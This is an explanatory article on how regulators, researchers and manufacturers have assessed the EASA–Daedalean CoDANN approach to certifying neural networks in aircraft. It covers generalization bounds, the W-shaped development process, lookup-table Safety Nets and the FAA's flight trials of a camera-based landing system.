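# How regulators, researchers and industry have judged the CoDANN approach to neural network assurance

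## What the CoDANN reports proposed

Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) is a pair of technical reports on how a developer might show that a neural network is safe enough to use in an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a regulator, wrote them with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that was developing autonomous flight control software. The first appeared in March 2020 and the second in May 2021. Both concentrate on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on example inputs paired with correct answers. Their worked examples are Daedalean's camera systems, a visual landing system in the first report and a visual traffic detector in the second.

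The central idea of the reports is *learning assurance*, the planned actions that give confidence that a trained model meets its requirements and performs adequately on unseen data. A month before the first report, EASA (2020) had made it one of the building blocks of trustworthy AI in its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0, and the project with Daedalean was meant to work out what it would involve. Much of the later argument about CoDANN is over whether one part of the proposal, a statistical guarantee about performance on data that the developers never used, is enough when a wrong output could bring down an aircraft.

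### Why the existing standards fit poorly

Aircraft developers work under standards that predate machine learning, mainly ARP4754A for whole systems and DO-178C for software. Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center observes that the grave consequences of failure compelled industry and regulators to adopt conservative design approaches.

Under ARP4754A, development follows a V. Engineers start at the top left with requirements for the aircraft, break these down into requirements for each subsystem and each item of software or hardware, and build the item at the bottom. They then work up the right-hand side, checking each level against its requirements. DO-178C also requires engineers to link source code to written requirements, so that a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it, or a piece of code to the requirement that explains why it is there.

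A neural network gives that reviewer very little to check. Its behaviour depends on parameters, usually millions of them, which a training algorithm sets from examples. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* that nobody can inspect or understand these parameters one by one. They were Daedalean staff reporting on a later project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and they review both CoDANN reports in detail. The network's code multiplies and adds the parameters, so an engineer could trace that code to a requirement, test it thoroughly, and still not know whether the network will find a runway in haze. Nobody can define in pixels everything that counts as a runway either, so the written requirement is incomplete and the examples have to supply the rest. *Formulating a Learning Assurance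 Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the shortcomings of the existing standards to the same shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

A company that wanted to sell such a system therefore had no *means of compliance*, a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a requirement is met. EASA and Daedalean acknowledged this gap in their joint press release of March 2020, reproduced in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020).

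### Performance on data nobody has seen

The landing system shows what must replace traceable code. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. In daylight and good visibility, the system finds hard-surface runways in the image and, during descent, gives the aircraft's position relative to the chosen runway and its deviation from the glide slope. A radio-based instrument landing system provides much the same guidance but needs ground equipment.

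To build the network, the developers collect images of runways, annotate each one with the right answer, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until the average error on the training set is small. A small training error proves little, because a large network can memorise the images and their answers. So the developers measure the error again on the validation set, change the design, retrain and compare. After enough rounds, the validation images have influenced the model too, which makes a good score on them less reliable. The developers therefore hold back the test set until they have chosen a model, then use it to measure performance on images that did not affect the choice.

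The error that matters in flight is the expected error over all the images the camera might deliver, which nobody can measure directly. The *generalization gap* is the difference between a model's error on the data used to build it and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. A *generalization bound* is an upper limit on this gap that holds with a stated probability. Developers can derive an *a priori bound* before testing, from the amount of training data and the complexity of the model family, but for large networks it tends to be very loose. They can instead use results on held-out data to calculate a *test-set bound* on the expected error, which does not depend on the model's complexity.

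The mathematics behind the bounds assumes that the training, validation and test images, and the images from every later flight, are independent draws from one probability distribution. If the developers photographed runways only in summer, their network could pass every test with a sound bound, but the bound would not cover a landing in snow, because the distribution behind it included no snow. Frames from a camera on final approach are also not independent, because they are nearly copies of one another. A thousand frames from one landing therefore contain far less information than one frame from each of a thousand landings. Balduzzi and colleagues had to measure how long their network's errors stayed correlated.

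The developers therefore need to define the distribution. They can start from the *operational design domain* (ODD), the specified conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the traffic detector, the current edition of the second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), gives limits such as daylight from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, a minimum altitude of 300 feet above the ground and a maximum roll angle of 60 degrees. Developers can add measures taken from the images, such as brightness and contrast. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that explicit parameters may still miss aspects of the operating space that are hard to put into words. They suggest also using an algorithm to extract a description from a large pool of unlabelled images. That description is likely to capture more but is harder for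 a person to interpret.

### The W-shaped process

The *W-shaped process* is a development cycle intended to make this reasoning hold in practice. It adds steps for data, training and model verification to the V-shaped cycle usual in aviation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) calls the result a "double V". The first V covers developing and testing the trained model, and the second covers implementing and verifying the version that runs on the aircraft.

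Cima and colleagues first describe the cycle's requirements management stage, which is ordinary systems engineering under ARP4754A. Engineers write down what the landing system has to do and allocate part of it to the network. The written requirements include the conditions and the accuracy that everything later has to match.

In data management, the team collects, annotates and processes the three sets of images. The evidence from this stage is the datasets and the grounds for trusting them. Balduzzi and colleagues take the criteria for judging the data from DO-200B, an existing standard for aeronautical data. They interpret accuracy as small annotation and sensor errors, and completeness as enough images, drawn independently from the intended distribution.

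In learning process management, the team must choose the metrics, the candidate architectures, the strategy for selecting among them, and the training software and hardware before training begins. A reviewer can then compare this plan with what the team did. Model training repeats training and validation, and ends with a single model and its validation results.

The next step is learning process verification, in which the team evaluates that one model on the test set. This step yields the performance guarantee on unseen data and a collection of failure cases for the safety assessment. Cima and colleagues call the 2020 wording of the step "somewhat misleading" and correct it. They explain that the loop of training and validation belongs entirely to the previous step and must not involve the test set. A team may evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because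 keeping whichever model scores best turns the test set into a second validation set, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

The second V starts with model implementation, which is all the work needed to run the trained model on the aircraft's computer. In inference model verification and integration, engineers check execution time and memory use, as they would for any avionics software, and whether the model is still as accurate as it was before implementation. Next, in independent data and learning verification, the team confirms that it used each dataset correctly and that the data were complete and representative. The 2020 report called this step "data verification"; EASA renamed it in its first guidance on machine learning, of April 2021, and the second CoDANN report adopted the new name. The cycle ends with requirements verification, again under ARP4754A.

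If training falls short, or verification uncovers a bias in the data, Balduzzi and colleagues consider it acceptable for the team to go back a step and collect more images, provided that it assesses whether doing so undermines the guarantee.

### From images to hazards

The W-shaped process yields evidence about one component, but a regulator has to judge the whole system. Together, the two reports connect that evidence to a judgment about the system in six connected steps. The result comes close to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

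The first link is representative data, which means the runway images must reflect the conditions in which the landing system will fly. Developers use those data and the evaluation results to derive the second link, the performance guarantee on unseen data. In slides for a November 2020 symposium, EASA (2020) called this guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. The guarantee limits the average error over the data distribution, but not the error on any single image the system sees in flight.

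The third link is preserving that guarantee on the aircraft's hardware. To make a network run in real time, engineers may prune it, which removes some of its parameters, or quantize it, which stores them at lower precision. Both operations change the function the network computes, so a bound for the original model does not automatically apply to the modified one. The 2020 project mostly left out hardware, and the 2021 project covered it at length. Graphics processors, the usual hardware for neural networks, raise certification problems of their own. An appendix on these remained confidential until Daedalean released it, and the page for EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) dates the updated edition to January 2024.

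The fourth link checks the same-distribution assumption while the system is flying. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those the model was trained and tested on, so the model's guarantees do not apply to it. In the landing system, a separate monitor scores each image so that the rest of the system can avoid relying on answers the guarantees don't cover. The monitor also makes mistakes, and Balduzzi and colleagues plot its precision and recall and show examples it missed.

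The fifth link is filtering over successive frames. Conventional software compares each new estimate of the aircraft's position with the preceding ones and smooths out the noise. In the traffic detector, the filter treats a detection in a single frame as tentative and reports it only after confirmation. It can also extrapolate an aircraft's path through frames in which the network misses it. Cima and colleagues keep machine learning out of the filtering to make the safety analysis easier. Filtering handles intermittent errors well, but if the network mistook a straight road for a runway in frame after frame, the filter would have nothing to correct it with. This is why the correlation of errors over time matters.

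The last step is the system-level safety assessment. Engineers list the ways the function can fail, judge how severe each failure would be, and work out how the components contribute to it. For the landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues draw up fault trees for loss of landing guidance and for erroneous guidance, in both cases without any indication to the pilot. The severity of a failure determines the *design assurance level* (DAL), which grades the rigour required in aviation from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). A landing aid for a pilot who can look out of the window is therefore an easier case than the same network steering an autonomous aircraft. In the same slides, EASA judged traditional safety assessment compatible with neural networks "with some adaptations".

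Each step depends on the ones before it. If the images don't represent the conditions in which the network will operate, the guarantee doesn't apply to those conditions, and engineers then put a wrong figure for the network into an otherwise correct safety assessment.

### Authorship and standing

Both reports came out of Innovation Partnership Contracts, under which a company benefits from EASA's expertise and EASA learns about a new technology early enough to look for gaps in its rules. The first contract ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and produced a 135-page report, of which EASA and Daedalean published 104 pages. The bibliography of *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) credits that report to nine authors. The second contract ran from July 2020 to May 2021, and its report was published on 21 May, according to Aviation Today (2021). Six people from EASA and seven from Daedalean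 signed the second report, with one principal author from each side.

Neither report is a regulation. The second opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it is binding advice or creates an expectation of any future certification or approval. Daedalean holds all copyright.

Daedalean was also a prospective applicant. Daedalean's *The vision of the future AI enhanced cockpit* (2022) describes the company as helping regulators adapt their rules, and on the same page sets out its plan to certify its own visual systems, starting with PilotEye. On its website, Daedalean presents the two reports as preparatory work for certifying neural networks in Europe. Such a company stands to gain if the regulator adopts a process the company already follows. EASA got to study a real product instead of a hypothetical one, and later used the landing system as a worked example in its concept paper, alongside a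 taxiing system from a contract with Boeing.

EASA and Daedalean co-wrote the CoDANN reports, so their praise for the approach carries less weight. The same applies to the report on the FAA project, the first extended trial of the W-shaped process on this landing system, because Daedalean's staff wrote it. EASA's considered view has to come from the guidance it later issued in its own name.

The announcements of March 2020 already differed in tone. According to the press release, the project's analyses showed that guaranteeing safety for neural networks was feasible "at the appropriate levels of criticality", though David Haber, who led Daedalean's work on the project, added that full certification would take more work. In its own notice, EASA called the W-shaped cycle a "key enabler" for certification. It also said that the project had relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case,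 and that it still had to generalise and complement the results before they could become guidance.

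## Whether statistical guarantees are enough: EASA's changing answer

In slides from November 2020, EASA called a generalization guarantee crucial but put no number on it. It still spoke of providing guarantees in its draft guidance of April 2021, which Aviation Today (2021) covered. By Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA had softened this wording but made its demands on developers more exact. It now described the main challenge as providing "an adequate level of confidence" that trained models would perform adequately on unseen operational data.

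Under Objective LM-04 of Issue 02, an applicant for approval "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" in the planning stage, before training. These bounds are a prediction of how much worse the model might do on new data. Under Objective LM-14, the applicant should then verify them on the test set in the verification stage, after training. Neither objective is law, but EASA may refer to them in individual certification projects. It presents them as usable but not definitive.

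### The bound EASA printed

Issue 02 gives an example of a generalization bound, from a line of theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in 1971. With probability greater than 1 − δ,

G < √( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

G is the generalization gap, measured here from the model's error on the training set, and n is the number of training examples. The model family's complexity, d, is its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples to which the family can fit every possible assignment of two labels. The accepted chance that the bound fails because the training set was an unlucky draw is δ. This probability is taken over possible training sets, so 99% confidence in the bound does not mean that the network will be right on 99% of landings.

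An example, using natural logarithms, shows how loose the bound is. Take a VC dimension of 1 million, which is modest for a network that processes images, and a δ of 0.01. With 1 million training images, the bound on the gap is about 0.83, so a network that made no errors in training might still be wrong on 83% of new images. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 124 billion images. A common textbook version adds 1 to the first logarithm, which raises the bound from 0.83 to 1.30. That gives no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

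EASA knew this and credited the finding to the first CoDANN report. It wrote that for large models the bounds "are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". EASA had made a quantified bound an objective, then conceded a page later that the classical way of deriving one rarely works for the networks applicants want to certify. It did not rule out sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

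In the meantime, EASA points applicants to test-set bounds, which require a large test set in addition to the training data. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. With m test images, the expected error exceeds the measured error by more than √(log(1/δ) / 2m) with probability at most δ. For example, 10,000 independent images give a margin of about 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. If the network gets 2% of them wrong, the developer can conclude with that confidence that its expected error is below about 3.5%. A margin of one point requires about 23,000 images, compared with 124 billion for the a priori bound.

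A developer who calculates the bound from the test set cannot use the same test set as an independent check on it. EASA's two objectives, LM-04 and LM-14, then reduce to a single measurement, and the developer has no prediction made before training.

### Two objectives in Proposed Issue 03

EASA separated the two kinds of evidence in Proposed Issue 03, of June 2026. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) maps the earlier objectives to the new ones. The a priori component of LM-04 becomes S-LM-06, and the component established after testing becomes part of SU-LM-14, as does LM-14. The letters S and U in the prefixes seem to stand for supervised and unsupervised learning. If so, EASA would expect an a priori bound only from developers who use supervised learning.

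Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center think bounds from statistical learning theory are still too loose to meet S-LM-06 for large networks. They have a reason to welcome the split, because their own design pairs a network with a lookup table of its known errors and meets SU-LM-14 without statistics, but their point about S-LM-06 holds regardless. Under Issue 02, a good test-set bound could satisfy all of LM-04. If the final text keeps the split, an applicant with a large network will have to state separately what it could predict before testing.

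Proposed Issue 03 is not final. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August, and EASA's consultation page still listed it as a proposal in early December.

### Tighter bounds

The complaint about loose bounds is older than EASA's guidance. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) made it in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, in the month the first CoDANN report appeared, though they were criticising the wider theory rather than CoDANN. They noted that bounds based on VC dimension fail for deep networks because of their large capacity, even though these networks often perform very well on new data. A loose bound is therefore weak evidence against a network, since it mostly shows that the proof has to cover every model in the network's family, including ones that training would never produce.

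Researchers have tried to get round this by measuring something other than the size of the family. A compression bound uses the complexity of a much smaller network that is shown to do nearly the same job. EASA cites a 2018 result of this kind, as do Kaindl and Kramer, who say it still missed the measured error by orders of magnitude but ranked models in roughly the right order. The ranking could help a developer choose between models, but an engineer could not use the bound in a hazard calculation.

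PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a probability distribution over models. The penalty depends on how far training has moved that distribution from one the developer fixed beforehand, so a large network does not necessarily have a large penalty. *Tighter Generalisation Bounds via Interpolation* (Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues, 2024) gives a general recipe for deriving new bounds of this type. *Bound to Disagree* describes existing bounds for deep learning as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or limited to particular kinds of model. Its method is to train a simpler surrogate model that has a tight bound, then bound how often the surrogate and the real network disagree. Measuring disagreement needs no annotations, so the method would suit a company with many hours of unlabelled flight video.

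These methods might eventually satisfy an a priori objective. They matter less to a developer who can obtain a large test set, since Hoeffding's inequality already gives a usable margin. But both kinds of bound depend on assumptions about the data, and most of the remaining objections are about these assumptions.

### Frames, cameras and rare conditions

Daedalean's own staff raised the problem of correlated video frames in their report on the FAA project. If an error typically persisted for 100 frames, for example, a recording of 300,000 frames would carry about as much information as 3,000 independent images. The failure rate the developer could demonstrate would then be a hundred times higher than if every frame were independent. Counting only widely spaced frames, or whole landings, solves the problem but makes test data much more expensive.

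A second difficulty is that conditions in operation may differ from those in development. Kaindl and Kramer point out that developers can cause this themselves. A team that finds its network weak on unusual cases will naturally collect more of them, so its training data no longer follow the distribution found in operation. In Issue 02, EASA gives the example of a team that develops with one camera and flies with another.

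EASA's reply is to test the data. For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, it suggests standard statistical tests of whether the dataset has the intended distribution. It concedes that such tests might be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. For images it points to a method from the first CoDANN report, a discriminator that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. Developers need no annotations to check whether the discriminator gives suitable data a high probability and unsuitable data a low one, as it should. In flight, a monitor has to do a similar job on single images. Kaindl and Kramer wanted something close to this, a classifier that may interpolate between familiar cases but gives no answer outside them.

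Even when the distribution is right, a low average error can hide a condition in which the network is dangerously unreliable. Kaindl and Kramer compare the problem to hardware, which fails at different rates at different temperatures, and suggest separate distributions for separate contexts, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city. In aviation, if 10 of 10,000 test images showed a wet runway under low sun, the network could fail on all ten and add only 0.1 percentage points to its average error.

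EASA deals with this under several other objectives. Applicants should test the model's stability at edge and corner cases throughout the ODD, and its robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. Under Objective LM-16, they should also confirm that the performance evaluation covered every pair of ODD parameters. This pairwise check is practical. For example, ten parameters, each divided into five bands, give 1,125 pairs of bands. If 250,000 test images are spread evenly, each pair gets 10,000, and the developer can claim a margin of about 2.4 points for all the pairs at once. But all ten parameters together have nearly 10 million combinations. The check could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, or one that depends on a condition nobody listed.

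Christensen and colleagues go further and conclude that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. They are right, but their alternative needs a complete table of correct outputs, which exists for some collision-avoidance logic but not for images of runways.

EASA left much of the detail to MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project funded under the EU's Horizon Europe programme. In Issue 02 it expected the project to refine the means of compliance for LM-04 and LM-14, and for data completeness, representativeness and robustness. Slides from a May 2023 EASA stakeholder day describe one of the project's tasks as a "generalization guarantee". The researchers were to define protocols that help models generalise, taking account of data quality and volume, and to obtain quantifiable guarantees. They reported that developers seldom address data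 completeness and representativeness in their own right, and that there were "almost no dedicated tools" for doing so.

By the time of Issue 02, MLEAP had proposed techniques for checking the premise of a generalization bound. One arranges the samples by their combinations of features, so that engineers can see which combinations are scarce. Another uses entropy, a measure of how varied the content is, to find regions of the data so complex that the dataset probably has too few examples of them. A third compares samples across datasets to judge, for example, whether the test set represents the same conditions as the training set. These techniques don't tighten the bound, but checking its premise may be more useful because the premise fails so easily.

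### From error rates to hazard rates

Kaindl and Kramer also proposed a way to use a generalization bound in hazard analysis. The developer trains a classifier, estimates its error rate in controlled experiments and adds the bound to that estimate. If the total is too high, the developer collects more data and repeats the process. Once it is low enough, safety engineers include it in the hazard analysis, along with the chance that the computer running the network fails. They then check that each hazard stays below its tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency that the safety requirements permit.

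This is a stricter requirement than ordinary software has to meet in current practice. Under ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, engineers infer that the risk from software is acceptable from how rigorously it was developed, and do not estimate the probability that it will fail. Kaindl and Kramer hoped that explicit probabilities would make safety cases for neural networks better than those for conventional software. They were writing a vision paper and did not try the framework on a real system.

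The difficulty is the amount of testing required. To show at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 474,000. For a catastrophic failure on a large airliner, the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, the developer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying. These figures are also illustrations, but no choice of bound changes them much.

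Developers therefore rely on the architecture around the network to close this gap. Suppose a tracking filter accepts a false runway only after five wrong frames in a row, and the network errs on 3.5% of frames. If the errors were independent, the probability that all five frames in a given run are wrong would be about 5 in 100 million. If the cause of the first error is still in view for the next four frames, the probability stays close to 3.5%. The developer therefore has to show with data how independent the errors are.

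EASA does not rely on statistical guarantees alone. In Issue 02 it calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess", and it sets separate objectives for mitigating the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the "black box". Cima and colleagues had been more tentative about explainability in the second CoDANN project, where one of their aims was to identify gaps in learning assurance that explainability techniques could fill, "if any".

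The limits EASA sets on using the method are the clearest sign of how far it trusts it. For supervised learning, EASA will initially approve only applications whose machine-learning components contain no items at IDAL A or B, the two most demanding design assurance levels. It says that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that means of compliance at the highest levels do not yet exist for some of the harder objectives. For unsupervised learning, the highest level allowed is IDAL D, partly because objective LM-04 is harder to satisfy.

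Designers of conventional systems can often assign a component a lower level if an independent component would contain its failures. Issue 02 rules out such reductions for items within a machine-learning component, so developers can't use them to get around the ceiling. A developer may still surround the network with monitors and filters, but cannot use them to justify lowering an item from level B to level C. The rule is stricter than it needs to be on the arithmetic alone, since a well-designed independent monitor does reduce risk, but it makes sense if EASA doubts that anyone can yet verify that the monitor is independent.

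So EASA currently considers statistical evidence insufficient for the functions whose failure would be most severe, even alongside everything else it asks for. It has promised to revisit the limits as experience accumulates. Its first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025, are similarly cautious. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

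## What researchers, the FAA and manufacturers kept or replaced

When the second CoDANN report appeared in May 2021, Cima and colleagues listed five publications that had cited the first. They included work by Forsberg and colleagues on the challenges of using neural networks in safety-critical applications, by Asaadi and colleagues on integrating machine learning into aircraft, and by Schwalbe and colleagues on structuring a safety argument for neural networks in cars. Devitt and colleagues cited it in the trust and safety part of an Australian robotics roadmap. Judging by their subjects, these publications cited CoDANN as background to a wider problem, not to test it.

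The fifth was a white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, from DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Québécois research project whose industrial members include Airbus, Thales, Renault and Continental. Cima and colleagues call its findings compatible with CoDANN's, as do Balduzzi and colleagues. Agreement from DEEL would be meaningful support for CoDANN, but both judgements come from people who worked on CoDANN or for Daedalean.

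Later researchers adopted the W-shaped process more often than they disputed it. The MLEAP consortium proposed a development pipeline that EASA describes as a practical implementation of the process. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use an extended version. They think the original is not enough to develop an AI-based system safely, and favour a more agile, DevOps-style cycle. DevOps is a software practice that joins development to operation. Cima and colleagues had not addressed the related question of what happens when a company retrains its model after certification.

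Substantive criticism of the two reports themselves is rare, partly because people now encounter the ideas through EASA. Christensen and colleagues, for example, credit the W-shaped process to EASA's concept paper, so they are criticizing EASA's version. Citation counts therefore probably understate CoDANN's influence, and they also make the reports look less disputed than the method they proposed.

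*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* found that EASA's objectives require developers to define an ODD but lack methods for deriving one. Two teams defined it differently for the same collision-avoidance system. The MLEAP researchers used the network's input parameters, such as range and bearing, while another team added weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues treat the two definitions as equivalent for their purposes. That is reasonable for a network that receives only numbers, but for a camera the weather changes the input itself.

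### A lookup table in place of a statistical guarantee

Safety Nets, the design that Christensen and colleagues studied, keep the W-shaped process but replace the statistical guarantee. They are meant for ACAS X, the planned successor to today's airborne collision-avoidance system. Its designers calculated a score for every possible advisory in every modelled encounter and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the highest score. The raw table is hundreds of gigabytes, but a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it will get some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

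Christensen and colleagues worked with two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They divided the HCAS table among 40 small networks and the VCAS table among nine. After training, they compared each network's advisory with the original at every grid point in its part of the table. Wherever the two differed, they stored the correct advisory in a separate lookup table. In flight, the software checks this lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

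| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 813,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on the flight computer, whereas even a reduced version of the ACAS X table needs at least 4 GiB.

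CoDANN relies on statistics because developers test a sample of inputs and have to draw conclusions about the rest. On the grid, the team can test every input. It can therefore use the same data for training, validation and testing, which would invalidate an ordinary W-shaped project, and need not limit how much the network memorises. The combined system makes no errors on the grid, so it has no generalization gap there. A poorly trained network only makes the lookup table bigger. However, errors are judged against the original table, so a Safety Net also reproduces any mistakes in that table.

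Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring scores, but this Safety Net rounds each encounter to the nearest point and gives the advisory stored there. If the 41 bearing values in HCAS are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. Near the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right", that might change the advisory, and checking every grid point gives no assurance about such cases.

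An earlier version, published by Damour and colleagues in 2021, was stronger in this respect. They divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification tools to try to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's entries. But they did this only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach, and their networks took up at least 122 MB. Christensen and colleagues checked all the time values in both systems but left coverage between grid points to future work.

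They also warn that a production system would be much larger. One partition of the full ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, would have about 1.2 billion states. If its network erred as often as the HCAS networks do, the lookup table would need about 4.2 million entries. At the present 210 bytes per entry, the table for that partition alone would take up about 880 MB, more than the flight computer can hold. The team proposes a more compact encoding that would reduce this to around 55 MB, so the approach might still work at full scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

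Safety Nets do not carry over to Daedalean's landing system. The network that extracts the runway's geometry takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. With 256 levels per colour, there are about 10 to the power of 118,370 possible images. Developers cannot check them all, and have no table of correct answers to check them against, so for cameras they still have to base their argument on a sample of images.

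### The FAA's study with Daedalean

The FAA examined the camera case in the project that Balduzzi and colleagues reported on. The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021, partly to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's own certification processes. The report is dated November 2021, but the FAA did not release it until 23 May 2022, according to a press release carried by AVweb (2022).

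On 31 March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated a prototype to FAA staff in Florida, using a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. The report's summary lists 18 approaches over two flights, though its appendix charts 20. Some were to runways that Daedalean had used to train the network, and others were to Vero Beach, which was not in the training data.

On the first approach, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. It also worked on the unseen runways, but with several kinds of failure:

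- During sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could run the runway detector only every 1.4 seconds.
- On two approaches to one of the Vero Beach runways, a parallel runway came into view first. The system never locked on to the right one and gave no guidance.
- Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.
- On another runway it underestimated distance and altitude, because the runway width in its database was slightly wrong.
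- In the evening, FAA pilots said that they could see the runway when the system could not detect it.

Several of these failures came from outside the network, which supports the CoDANN approach of assessing the whole system. The river error is more troubling. A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs should catch that kind of mistake, but Daedalean had disabled the monitor for the flights because it was unfinished. In later offline tests, its scores clearly separated false detections from real runways, but the flights provided no evidence about the monitor, on which the guarantee depends.

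The statistical evidence was also incomplete. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated only test-set bounds, and they assumed, "for the sake of the example (and optimistically)", that a million test images would give the same results as the validation set. They left out one runway where the errors were biased. They also treated the million images as independent, although they had found that errors typically stayed correlated for about three seconds. At six frames per second, a million frames are equivalent to about 55,000 independent ones, so the margins on the average errors should be roughly four times as wide.

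Collecting a million frames would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and annotating them would take 20 people about six weeks. If the frames had to be independent, collecting them would take more than 800 hours. That is expensive but not absurd for a company that wants to sell a certified product. Covering the operating conditions may be harder. When the team divided three position parameters into ten bands each, about 30% of the 1,000 combinations contained no training or validation data. Many of the empty combinations were dangerous to fly, such as steep approaches far to one side.

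Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well, that they understood its failures, and that the work provides all the elements of a complete safety assessment. These are Daedalean's own conclusions and, according to a notice at the front, the findings are not FAA policy. The study shows that a competent team can carry out the W-shaped process on a real product, but other applicants cannot learn from it whether the FAA would accept the result.

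### What the joint standard took from the W-shaped process

Both regulators take part in a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that publish engineering standards for aviation. The committee has been working on machine learning since 2019, and its main draft is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If both regulators recognise the finished standard, a manufacturer could use the same means of compliance with both, as it can with DO-178C for software.

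*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, is the fullest published account of the draft. They work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all of which might have to follow the standard. The committee kept learning assurance and a W-shaped process much like EASA's. It also drew on the DEEL white paper, the automotive standard UL 4600 and AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component during its development.

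The draft adds a layer between the standards for whole systems and those for individual software and hardware items, because engineers cannot verify at the level of a single item that the implemented model still behaves like the trained one. They have to check that after integration. CoDANN raised the same concern about preserving a guarantee when a network moves to aircraft hardware.

The first release will cover only IDAL C and D. The committee, which works by consensus, has not agreed on guidance for A or B. EASA set the same limit for supervised learning.

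The standard is also late. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the same month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they were aiming for June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The working group's page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time for the agency's own rules on AI.

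### The FAA's objection

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft joint standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. The objection is not to CoDANN, but it would also apply to anyone who offered the W-shaped process as evidence in its own right.

In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to set requirements for each and then show that the deployed system meets them:

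- precision, or how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour, both intended (inside the ODD) and unintended (outside it)
- expected error, a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions
- level of confidence, a quantitative statistical assessment of how good an output is
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input is disturbed
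- data completeness, meaning that the data cover the whole domain of valid inputs

Much of this list is already in CoDANN. Its test-set bounds limit expected error, and its data management stage is supposed to establish completeness. The FAA is keeping most of CoDANN's measurements but giving less weight to the process around them. Giving the process less weight is sensible up to a point, since a team can follow every step and still produce a poor model. But some of the measurements depend on the process. For example, if a team chose its model by test-set score, only the development records would show that the score was unreliable.

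Collins Aerospace provides the main example of the FAA's approach. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a function at DAL D, where the pilot can ignore bad advice. It sent the FAA a white paper describing the network, its ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions case by case.

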